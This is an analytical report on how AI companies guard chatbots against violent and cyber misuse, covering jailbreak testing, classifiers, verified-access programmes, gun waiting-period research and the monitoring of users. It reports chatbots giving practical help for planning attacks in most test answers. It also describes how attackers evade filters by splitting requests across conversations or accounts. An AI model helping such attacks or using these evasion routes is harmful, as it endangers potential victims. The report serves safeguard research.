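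The US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the problem has since been fixed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A thousand hours of testing is far less than the public can do. If 100,000 people each spend five minutes trying to break a new model, they spend more than 8,000 hours in total.

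Fable 5 can also limit the damage without refusing. When its classifiers detect a hacking request, the system falls back to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. A user who keeps triggering the classifiers therefore gets help only from the weaker model. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but says that its wide safety margin still blocks some harmless requests.

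FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, automatically combining known jailbreak techniques. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Two other companies' models were far cheaper to break. A $14,000 cost would make most small frauds unprofitable, but Clymer and colleagues' novice attacker has up to $30,000, so an especially determined one might spend that much. However, $14,000 is a minimum, and the estimate assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

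### Chatbots and users who hint at violence

Most of the attackers described earlier asked about guns, explosives and publicity, and did not need help with biological weapons or hacking. The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN is closer to their cases. In November and December 2025, testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings.

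Each conversation had four prompts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The first two suggested the user was thinking about violence. For example, the user asked how to make bullies regret what they had done and then about famous school shooters. In the other two, the user asked for help, such as a map of a particular school or a place to buy a gun. The testers ran each combination twice, which gave 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all.

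Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of answers and discouraged violence in only 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. Claude did best, refusing practical help in 49 of its 72 answers (68%). In one refusal, it pointed to the pattern of the user's questions and gave contact details for crisis services.

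In response, Meta and Microsoft told reporters they had made fixes. Google pointed out that the testers had used an older Gemini model, and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to some prompts. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", but said it had updated its model to detect and refuse more violent requests. Character.AI, whose chatbot had encouraged violence in seven cases, pointed to the disclaimers on its service.

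The CCDH chose its own scenarios, and companies have since replaced some of the models, so the exact rates may no longer apply. Still, the chatbots helped so often that these objections seem unlikely to explain most of the result. A bigger limitation is that the test used a fixed set of prompts, without arguing with refusals or rewording questions. If each request had the same independent 32% chance of getting past Claude, at least one of five tries would succeed about 85% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because Claude may consistently refuse some questions and answer others.

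Classifiers like Anthropic's would not easily solve this problem. A company can block the subject of making nerve agents with little inconvenience to its users, because few of them need detailed instructions. But many people need a map of a school, and a request for one is suspicious only because of what the user said earlier. An attacker can leave out that context, or spread the questions over many conversations, which only monitoring across conversations could detect.

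A refusal also denies the user very little in these cases. A boy who cannot get a gun shop's address from a chatbot can find it on a map. The main benefit of a good answer is probably that it might lead an undecided user to talk to someone, so the low rate of discouragement (12%) may be more worrying than the high rate of help (75%).

### How safety cases turn effort into risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, Clymer and colleagues try to estimate yearly harm from the results of safeguard testing. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers record how long it takes to get one answered, then two, and so on. The developer then assumes that the safeguards would delay an attacker by the same amount of time.

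Let r be the number of answers an attacker has obtained, Q the number of requests per week that the attacker would make to an unguarded system, and E(r) the time it takes to get past the safeguards r times. The chances of success with and without safeguards are then related by

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In the earlier example, where safeguards add 12 weeks to an eight-week plan, the attacker has the same chance of success after 20 weeks as an unhindered attacker has after eight.

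The estimated risk therefore falls only if some attackers give up first, and Clymer and colleagues assume that effort discourages people. They also assume that the AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that developers can choose values that err on the side of caution.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year that all depend on the AI system, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the attacker gets all the answers. Some attackers would spend a year on the plan, and the rest would give up after ten weeks.

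| Share of attackers willing to spend a year | Successes per year without safeguards | Successes per year with a 12-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

The same test results can therefore support a claim that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm or none of it. If experts estimate that 10% of attackers are patient and the actual share is 30%, the true risk is three times the estimate.

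According to Klempner's rule, about half of attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. If so, an increase from eight weeks to 20 would leave 40% of them, and four successes a year. He doesn't explain how anyone measured this.

Clymer and colleagues count bans as a delay too. During the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds time to their score based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks. This is reasonable if an attacker can always open another account, but it means bans do not reduce the estimated risk from attackers with unlimited patience.

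If a ban can shut an attacker out for good, the estimate should include the chance of that happening. Suppose all 100 attackers are completely patient but have only one account each, and a single success gives an attacker a universal jailbreak and all the answers they need. If each account has the earlier 17% chance of success before it is banned, there would be 1.7 successful attacks a year instead of ten. With five accounts each, there would be six. A developer worried about patient attackers therefore needs to know how many of them can get another account and how long that takes.

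Patient attackers also make a sudden failure of the safeguards more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, which gives the developer time to respond within its one-month limit. But they assume the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. If ten blocked attackers a year never gave up, thirty would be waiting after three years, and all of them might try again in the week the jailbreak appeared.

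The method also suits slow attacks better than quick ones. It counts an effort as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open question. If an attacker needs a single answer minutes before a shooting, the developer has no time to patch anything.

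## Do delays and identity checks help when the attacker does not mind the effort?

Delays and identity checks can do more than discourage people, so they can help even when an attacker doesn't mind the effort. A patient attacker can wait out a delay, but the delay can give an impulse time to pass, and it gives friends, colleagues or the police longer to notice what someone is planning. An identity check ties an account to a real name. Requiring a credential, such as a job in a laboratory, keeps out everyone who doesn't have one.

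Identity checks exclude anyone who cannot get the required credential, however much they want to attack. Losing anonymity will not frighten someone who expects to die, but it makes a ban harder to evade and helps the police find the person before the attack. A delay gives others more time to notice the attacker, which helps only if the attacker reveals something and somebody acts on it. A delay can also let an impulse pass. This works when the attacker's indifference to effort and risk is temporary, as it may be in a rage or a suicidal crisis, but does little when the indifference comes from a settled belief.

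### Waiting periods for guns

The best evidence on delay comes from American gun laws. Some states make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting a handgun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) tracked every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014 and compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states, controlling for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other differences.

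States that choose to pass such a law may also be changing in other ways, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at the 19 states on which the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. Gun homicides fell by 17% in both analyses. Non-gun homicides did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have switched to other ways of killing. The results for suicide were less robust, and in some models people appeared to partly switch to other methods.

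The research organisation RAND reviewed the available studies in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) and rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate". But a later study by RAND researchers, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), found almost no effect on either.

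| Study | Years | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all changes in the law | 1970–2014 | 17% lower | 7% to 11% lower |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act only | 1990–1998 | 17% lower | 6% lower |
| Schell and colleagues (95% interval) | 1979–2019 | 1% lower (13% lower to 14% higher) | 2% lower (9% lower to 6% higher) |

A fall of 17% lies outside Schell and colleagues' range for homicides. Schell and colleagues measured how deaths changed from year to year in the five years after a new law, whereas Luca and colleagues compared averages over much longer periods. Schell and colleagues also assumed at the outset that a single gun law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls their estimates towards zero. But that assumption explains little of the gap, since by a rough calculation the estimated fall in homicides would still be only about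 2% without it.

The 17% figure is probably too high. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not allow for every change that differed between states, such as those in policing tactics and drug use, and both changed a great deal in the 1990s. Schell and colleagues' estimates are imprecise. They put the fall in all gun deaths at 5%, which is more than the fall in either homicides or suicides, although these together make up nearly all gun deaths.

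The evidence on suicide is somewhat stronger. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted a waiting period. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a further fall, as one would expect if the delay itself prevented suicides.

But some of their other results are odd. They report a 37% fall among white people, who account for most American gun suicides, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only 12% overall. When states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% but other suicides rose by 12.6%. A law about guns should have little effect on suicides without guns, so something else was probably changing in those states.

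*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) compares states that delayed handgun purchases with states that did not, after demand for guns jumped across the United States following the 2012 presidential election and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December. Over the next six months, homicide rates were 2% lower in the states with delays than in those without. Because the delay laws already existed, this comparison avoids the problem of states passing laws in response to violence.

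Their 2018 working paper estimated that the delays cut handgun sales by 14% during the surge. Sales did not fully catch up afterwards, so some buyers seem to have decided not to buy at all. The killings that the delays prevented appear to have arisen mostly from arguments and domestic violence, which suggests that delays mainly prevent impulsive violence.

### Attackers who plan for months

An FBI study suggests that a wait of a few days would be too short to stop most active shooters. For *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined police files on 63 attackers. They could establish the planning time in 34 cases, and 77% of those attackers had planned for a week or longer. Two-thirds had planned for at least a month, according to Security Magazine. The study left out attacks that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, so it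 overstates how much the average shooter plans.

A waiting period could still have disrupted some of these plans. Only 46% of the attackers spent a week or longer on preparation, which includes getting weapons. Mother Jones reports from the same study that in 40% of cases the shooter legally bought at least one weapon specifically for the attack. Someone who buys a gun on Monday for an attack on Thursday would have to postpone it. But an attacker who knows about the waiting period can buy the gun earlier, and one who takes a relative's gun, as the Florida State University suspect allegedly did, does not have to wait at all.

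A simple formula shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Suppose that an intention to attack has the same chance of fading every day, and that half of such intentions fade within h days. The share that outlasts a wait of d days is then

2^(−d/h)

If attackers' intentions have a half-life (h) of one day, fewer than 1% of them outlast a week's wait. If the half-life is 180 days, 97% outlast that wait, and even a three-month wait stops only 29% of the attackers. No wait that ordinary users would tolerate could have outlasted the intention of someone like Guy Edward Bartkus, the fertility clinic bomber.

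RAND's reviewers did not find that waiting periods prevent mass shootings. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs its gun policy project, told the magazine Governing that only bans on high-capacity magazines had even limited evidence behind them. Mass shootings are rare, though, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Against attackers who plan ahead, a delay helps mainly by giving other people more time to intervene. Silver and colleagues found that people around the shooters they studied had noticed four or five worrying behaviours on average, but many of these people did nothing. An extra week will not help if nobody reports what they have seen.

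An AI company could copy the waiting period by holding back certain answers for a day, and OpenAI's 24-hour pause after a warning is similar. Such a delay would have stopped someone from learning how to operate a gun three minutes before a shooting, if they had nowhere else to ask. The economists Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods reduce suicide less in counties near states without them, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). A chatbot user can switch to a competitor much faster than a gun buyer can drive to another state.

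### Verified access to stronger capabilities

In 2026, the leading AI companies used identity checks much more than deliberate delays. They restricted what the public could do with their models in cybersecurity and biology, then lifted some restrictions for people and organisations they had verified. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who uses them.

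Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Suppose Claude keeps blocking an independent researcher's attempts to confirm a software vulnerability. The researcher needs a paid plan and applies through an online portal, as either an individual or a business. An individual shows a passport, driving licence or other official photo ID, describes the security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier, Defense Access, within two days.

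Approval relaxes the filters for that tier's work but does not remove them. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

The higher tiers are for organisations only. A company that wants Red Team Access, which includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), must confirm that it runs background checks on staff. It must also show evidence of genuine testing work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

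OpenAI began a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Axios reported that by April it had a model for verified defenders, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber through the scheme. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device since 1 September. A stolen password is therefore no longer enough to take over a verified account.

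Google is more selective and gives cybersecurity models to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. It checks an applicant's security history and ethical record, and members must track which employees use the models and how. Google had not published its selection criteria when it announced one of these models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

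| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What access allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity and the security work they do | Malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of testing work and tighter security | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
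| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and security teams | For individuals, government ID and other identity checks | Models that are more permissive about security work |
| Google, cybersecurity | Selected organisations | Security history and ethical record | Threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis |
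| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and research purpose | Its main models for approved biology research |

Trusted access to AI for biology is mostly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to show that their research fits their institution's mission, and describes a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model. Anthropic runs an invite-only programme for vetted researchers, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services. Everyone else's blocked biology questions go to a less capable model. In July, Google widened access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

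These programmes barely affect the attackers described earlier, because they are aimed at people who need help that they could not easily find elsewhere.

### People who pass the check

An attacker may pass an identity check with a genuine passport. Matthew Livelsberger was a serving soldier, and nothing about his identity would have marked him as a threat. Checking criminal records would miss most attackers too. In Silver and colleagues' study, only 35% of the adult shooters had a previous conviction.

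Someone with real professional experience can pass verification quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had verified access by the afternoon. The programme should work that way for an honest researcher, but a dishonest one with the same background would presumably also get access, because the company can only check the background.

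Whether verified access reduces harm depends on how many attackers can get it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 determined attackers use the same moderately guarded system and each has a 10% chance of success, so about ten succeed. The company then tightens its public system, which cuts the chance to 2%, and gives verified users a less restricted version on which an attacker has a 60% chance.

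| Attackers who pass the check | Successes on the public system | Successes with verified access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

If five attackers are admitted to the programme, it halves the number of successful attacks, although most of the remaining ones come from verified users. The programme breaks even at about 14 attackers and does more harm than good above that. A company should therefore worry less about how many applicants it approves than about how likely a determined attacker is to be among them.

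OpenAI's biology terms ask an organisation to confirm that it has insider-risk controls and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These precautions make sense because colleagues know what a project needs and can see when someone's questions do not fit it. But they depend on the organisation keeping its promises, and an individual with Anthropic's Defense Access may have no colleagues to watch them.

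Checking identities also makes bans more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker's chance of success was 17% with one account and 97% with twenty, so an identity check that limits each person to one account would keep even an endlessly patient attacker at 17%. This works on attackers who fear no consequences, but not on those who can borrow or buy other people's identities.

Gun licensing gives some evidence that such checks can work. Some states require a permit to buy a handgun, which usually means applying to a local authority and passing a background check. In its final review, RAND (2026) reported increased confidence that these laws may reduce homicides. Permits also delay the purchase, so any effect may not come from the check alone.

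### Giving curious users something legal to break

An identity check may discourage curious users, whereas a harder puzzle would only attract them. Giving them a legal way to enjoy the same challenge would be better still.

Companies already offer vulnerability programmes and practice environments. In a vulnerability programme, often called a "bug bounty", a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems and report them privately. Practice environments are deliberately vulnerable systems that people have permission to attack. Anthropic lets bounty hunters apply as individuals for Defense Access, which they can use for bounty research that follows the programme's rules.

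The formula for an attacker's decision can help estimate when such an outlet might work. In the first table, an illicit attempt scored 17.5 for the curious user, after subtracting 5 for the risk of punishment. A legal version of the same puzzle removes that risk and scores 22.5, so the user should prefer it. But if 10 of the 30 units of enjoyment came from breaking a rule, the legal version would score only 12.5, and the company would have to add a prize or recognition worth more than 5 units to make it the better choice.

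Status could matter as much as money, and a programme that forbids people from publishing their findings takes away their chance to impress fellow enthusiasts. Age is another obstacle. The Japanese 17-year-old who reportedly told police that he enjoyed finding weaknesses might have loved a bug bounty, but a programme built around professional work and official ID is a poor fit for a schoolboy.

A large number of participants would not show that a bounty programme diverts anyone from misuse. Many participants are professionals who would never have broken the law, and others may collect bounties while still breaking into systems illegally. The skills they learn are useful for both. To measure diversion, a company could identify users who seem to be jailbreaking its model for fun, invite a random half of them to a legal programme, and compare how many in each half keep jailbreaking the model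 outside it.

Bounties can be worthwhile even if they divert nobody from misuse, because a hobbyist who reports a jailbreak privately is not posting it where determined attackers can find it.

### What legitimate users lose

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology filter cut the number of questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If the update was as safe as the old filter, most of the earlier interruptions were unnecessary. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted work after a user is verified.

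Programmes that admit only institutions leave out independent biologists, however good their work is. In October 2026, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organisation away from its cybersecurity programme, including the legal environment where the organisation operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest security team can do little about its country's laws.

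Verified users also give up privacy. Anthropic can connect a member's legal name with what they ask, and it normally requires members to let it keep the data. A security researcher's data could include details of unfixed vulnerabilities, so a leak from Anthropic could help the attackers the programme is meant to keep out. Anthropic makes exceptions for some organisations and is developing a way for others to store the data themselves, but individuals have fewer options.

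Identity checks exclude people without documents. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical ID and does not accept photocopies, which rules out a refugee who has lost their passport. Requiring a paid plan is another barrier for people who cannot afford one or cannot pay online.

These burdens are easier to justify when they fall on few people. Most programmers never need verified access, because they can check their own code and fix known problems with the ordinary models. Requiring ID from every chatbot user would be a much bigger step. It would make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, but some of the aggrieved attackers would have shown their ID without hesitation. It might also stop people from asking about depression, abuse at home or their sexuality, including lonely teenagers who might have accepted help.

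## Can monitoring find attackers before they act?

Monitoring can work on attackers who do not fear punishment, do not mind effort and are willing to wait, because it requires only that they reveal something about their intentions and that someone notices in time. Lone attackers often reveal a great deal, but many harmless people write similar things to chatbots.

### What attackers give away

Researchers call it "leakage" when an attacker reveals their intent before the attack, either to other people or in writing. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. Other people knew of the person's extremist views in 79% of cases, family or friends knew of an intention to act in 64%, and someone knew details of the preparations in 58%. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone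 actors and found that most were bad at keeping secrets. The lone actors generally began to reveal their motives or abilities months or even years ahead.

Many attackers with personal grievances also reveal their plans beforehand. Of the 63 active shooters in Silver and colleagues' FBI study, 35 (56%) told someone what they intended or hinted at it. Among those under 18, seven out of eight did. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who carried out attacks in American workplaces, schools, shops and other public places between 2016 and 2020. About three-quarters had worried other people by what they said or did, and 57% had made others fear for someone's safety.

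Most of these warning signs appeared in person. In Silver and colleagues' study of shootings up to 2013, people noticed worrying behaviour through what the shooter said aloud in 95% of cases, and online in only 16%. The U.S. Secret Service found worrying online messages from 23% of the more recent attackers it studied, or 37% of those with a known online presence.

A chatbot company may now see more than these figures suggest, because it can read an attacker's questions as well as any boasts. The Florida State University suspect asked ChatGPT how much coverage a shooting there would get, although he did not announce a plan. On the other hand, the researchers knew how each case ended. Silver and colleagues counted subtle hints and boasts as leakage, and they acknowledge that some facts look more significant in retrospect than they did at the time.

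Friends and relatives often don't pass on what they hear. Silver and colleagues found no bystander who had reported leakage to the police, and suggest that people may have feared overreacting. Those who know an attacker best may also stay silent out of loyalty or disbelief. This is a good argument for automated monitoring, since a filter flags a message regardless of who wrote it.

However, a filter that looked only for explicit threats would miss most attackers. In 65% of Silver and colleagues' cases, the shooter never threatened a target directly. The Secret Service found that even attackers who threatened their victims rarely said where or when they would strike. It advises communities not to wait for a specific threat, so anyone looking for attackers has to take vaguer statements seriously.

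### How many harmless people say the same things?

These studies start with attackers, so they can show what share of shooters revealed their intent beforehand, but not what share of people who express such intent become shooters. Silver and colleagues could make almost no comparison with the general population, and they warn against treating the behaviours they list as predictions. The Secret Service also stresses that most people who behave in these ways never attack anyone.

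*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared survey answers from 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists. The researchers asked 706 of the adults the most sensitive questions directly. Of these, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, 7.1% had searched online for extremist material, and 11.9% had engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos. On this last measure, the researchers found no reliable difference between the public and the terrorists.

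The survey used a paid online panel, so it may not represent the public well, and some people probably lied. Clemmow and colleagues also tried an indirect method, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. It estimated that 15.0% of people had expressed a desire to hurt others, but also that minus 40% had interacted with extremists online, which is impossible, so it does little to confirm the survey's results.

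A single statement of violent intent reveals little about whether someone is planning an attack, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 64% of attackers tell someone they intend violence, which is the rate Gill and colleagues found for telling family and friends, and that 12.8% of everyone else says something similar. Someone who makes such a statement is then five times as likely to be an attacker as someone chosen at random from the population. If one person in ten million is planning an attack, the chance that the person who made the statement is planning one is about one in two million.

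Flagging users for an interest in earlier attacks has the same problem. In the Secret Service's study, 26 of the 180 attackers (14%) had an intense interest in previous mass attackers or serial killers. If 1% of a chatbot's billion users ask about a school shooting, flagging them all would flag ten million people, most of them presumably students, journalists, worried parents and true-crime fans, and might find 14 of every 100 attackers.

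### A hundred planners among a billion users

A company can combine many signs in one classifier and have people check the results. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack (these numbers are invented). If the classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users, it produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is a planner.

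Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 90% of the correct flags and 0.1% of the false ones, they end up with 81 planners and 100 innocent people. The company has narrowed a billion users down to 181, and nearly half of them are planning an attack. The result depends heavily on how many false flags get past the reviewers:

| Share of false flags that reviewers keep | Planners left | Innocent people left | Share who are planners |
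|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Keeping only 0.1% is hard because the filter has already removed the easy cases. The reviewers see people such as a novelist writing a convincing murderer or a man who rages about his former wife every night. Without meeting these people, the reviewers have to recognise 999 out of every 1,000 as harmless.

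A company could also make the filter stricter. If it caught only 60% of planners but wrongly flagged one user in 100,000, the same reviewers would end up with 54 planners and 10 innocent people. They would miss 27 more planners but read the private conversations of 90,000 fewer innocent users. Which filter is better depends partly on what the company does to the people it flags.

The workload matters too, because a flag can help prevent an attack only if someone reads it in time. Reviewing 100,000 flags at ten minutes each takes almost 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. If the filter produces that many false flags every day, by wrongly flagging one user in 10,000, the company needs about 2,400 reviewers on each day's shift. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with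 the disturbing messages it had to review.

All this assumes that planners reveal something to the chatbot. If 40 never do, the original filter and reviewers can find only about 49 of the 100.

Companies have published few of the numbers needed to judge how well their monitoring works. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The referrals could reflect excellent filtering, or they could include many harmless people and miss many dangerous ones. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be most useful if it included the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismissed, and how often the police found evidence of a plan.

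### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company looks for violent users. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what people write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide the user has broken the rules, or escalate the case.

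Staff investigate a small number of escalated cases more deeply, rating the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI can treat a threat as imminent and credible even if the user has not stated the target, means and timing. This fits the Secret Service's advice, but it relies more on reviewers' judgement, which leaves more room for error.

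Monitoring worked on at least one man who did not try to hide his intentions. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself. OpenAI reviewed the messages and alerted the FBI, and he was arrested. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

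The case shows that monitoring can catch someone who talks of killing himself and so may not care about prison. Nobody can know whether catching him prevented a murder. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

OpenAI's process resembles threat assessment, in which a team, usually drawn from several professions, makes a structured judgement about whether a person is moving towards violence. A threat assessment team can talk to the person's family, school or employer, whereas a company's reviewer mostly has the text of the conversations. In the Secret Service's study, 52% of attackers showed behaviour that was recognisable as a warning only to someone who knew more about them and their situation.

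Even people close to an attacker may each see only one warning sign. Before a gunman killed 23 people at a superstore in El Paso, Texas, in 2019, his mother called the police because she was worried about a gun he had bought, according to lawyers for the family. She reported no threats, and the officer did not ask for his name. Before the shooting, the gunman uploaded a manifesto explaining his hatred of immigrants. If he had discussed those views with a chatbot, the company running it might have seen them without learning about the gun.

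Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar mixture of classifiers and human review. Staff investigate accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Anthropic also looks for patterns of abuse across its service and monitors hacker forums and social media. But the document does not set out a separate procedure for users who may be planning violence, so outsiders can learn more about how OpenAI handles such users than about how Anthropic does.

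In the European Union, Anthropic combines its own detection with reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). User reports are important on social media, where strangers can see a threatening post. They are unlikely to expose an attacker who talks to a chatbot, because usually nobody else sees the conversation.

Anthropic publishes more figures about its mistakes, but they are a poor guide to mistakes about violence because they cover bans for every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or 11%. A year earlier, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 bans and about 1,000 successful appeals out of 35,000, or 3%. Appeals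 also reveal only the mistakes that users contest.

Google leaves some monitoring of its restricted cybersecurity models to the organisations that use them. This arrangement does not cover a member of the public who asks an ordinary chatbot about a local school.

### Putting separate conversations together

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can spread a harmful aim over requests that each look innocuous. A filter that judges one message at a time may therefore miss the aim, but someone who reads the account's whole history might notice it.

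A user's history helps because weak signs add up. Suppose a sign is ten times as common among users planning an attack as among other users. If 100 of a billion users are planning one, a single sign raises the chance that a user is among them from one in ten million to one in a million. Seven independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 50%.

Real signs are rarely independent, so together they provide less evidence than independent signs would. A lonely teenager who reads about school shootings is probably also more likely than average to be angry and to ask about guns. A crime novelist researching a book might show all seven signs.

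The Florida State University suspect's question about when the student union was busy meant little by itself, but it was more concerning alongside his repeated messages about suicide and his questions about Timothy McVeigh and school shooters. His most alarming questions came in the last hours before the attack, and he asked how to operate a gun too late for any human reviewer to respond. To stop him, a company would have had to act on the weaker signs of the previous weeks.

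A chatbot can respond faster than a reviewer if it has the earlier context. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one ChatGPT conversation to the next so that the model can answer more cautiously. Such a summary might have led ChatGPT to refuse the question about the gun, even if no employee had reviewed the account.

Companies have used similar methods mainly against organised misuse. Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then examines the summaries for worrying patterns, which helps it find hacking and automated influence operations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, and had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The examples included scammers and a Russian influence campaign. Such groups repeat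 the same behaviour, which makes them easier to recognise. A lone attacker may plan only one attack, which may not closely resemble anyone else's.

Some attackers also leave very little history. The Las Vegas bomber sent all his known prompts within an hour, so a system that needed weeks of messages would have had too little data to assess him. Anyone can shed their history by opening a new account, so Brown and colleagues' approach works only if each user keeps the same one.

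Planners are even harder to detect if they use several chatbots. In the earlier example, a company that sees six independent signs can put the chance that a user is a planner at about one in 11. If the user divides those signs equally between two companies, each sees only three and puts the chance at about one in 10,000. The companies could pool their data, but that would mean sharing the private conversations of a very large number of innocent people.

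### Does monitoring drive attackers away and silence people who need help?

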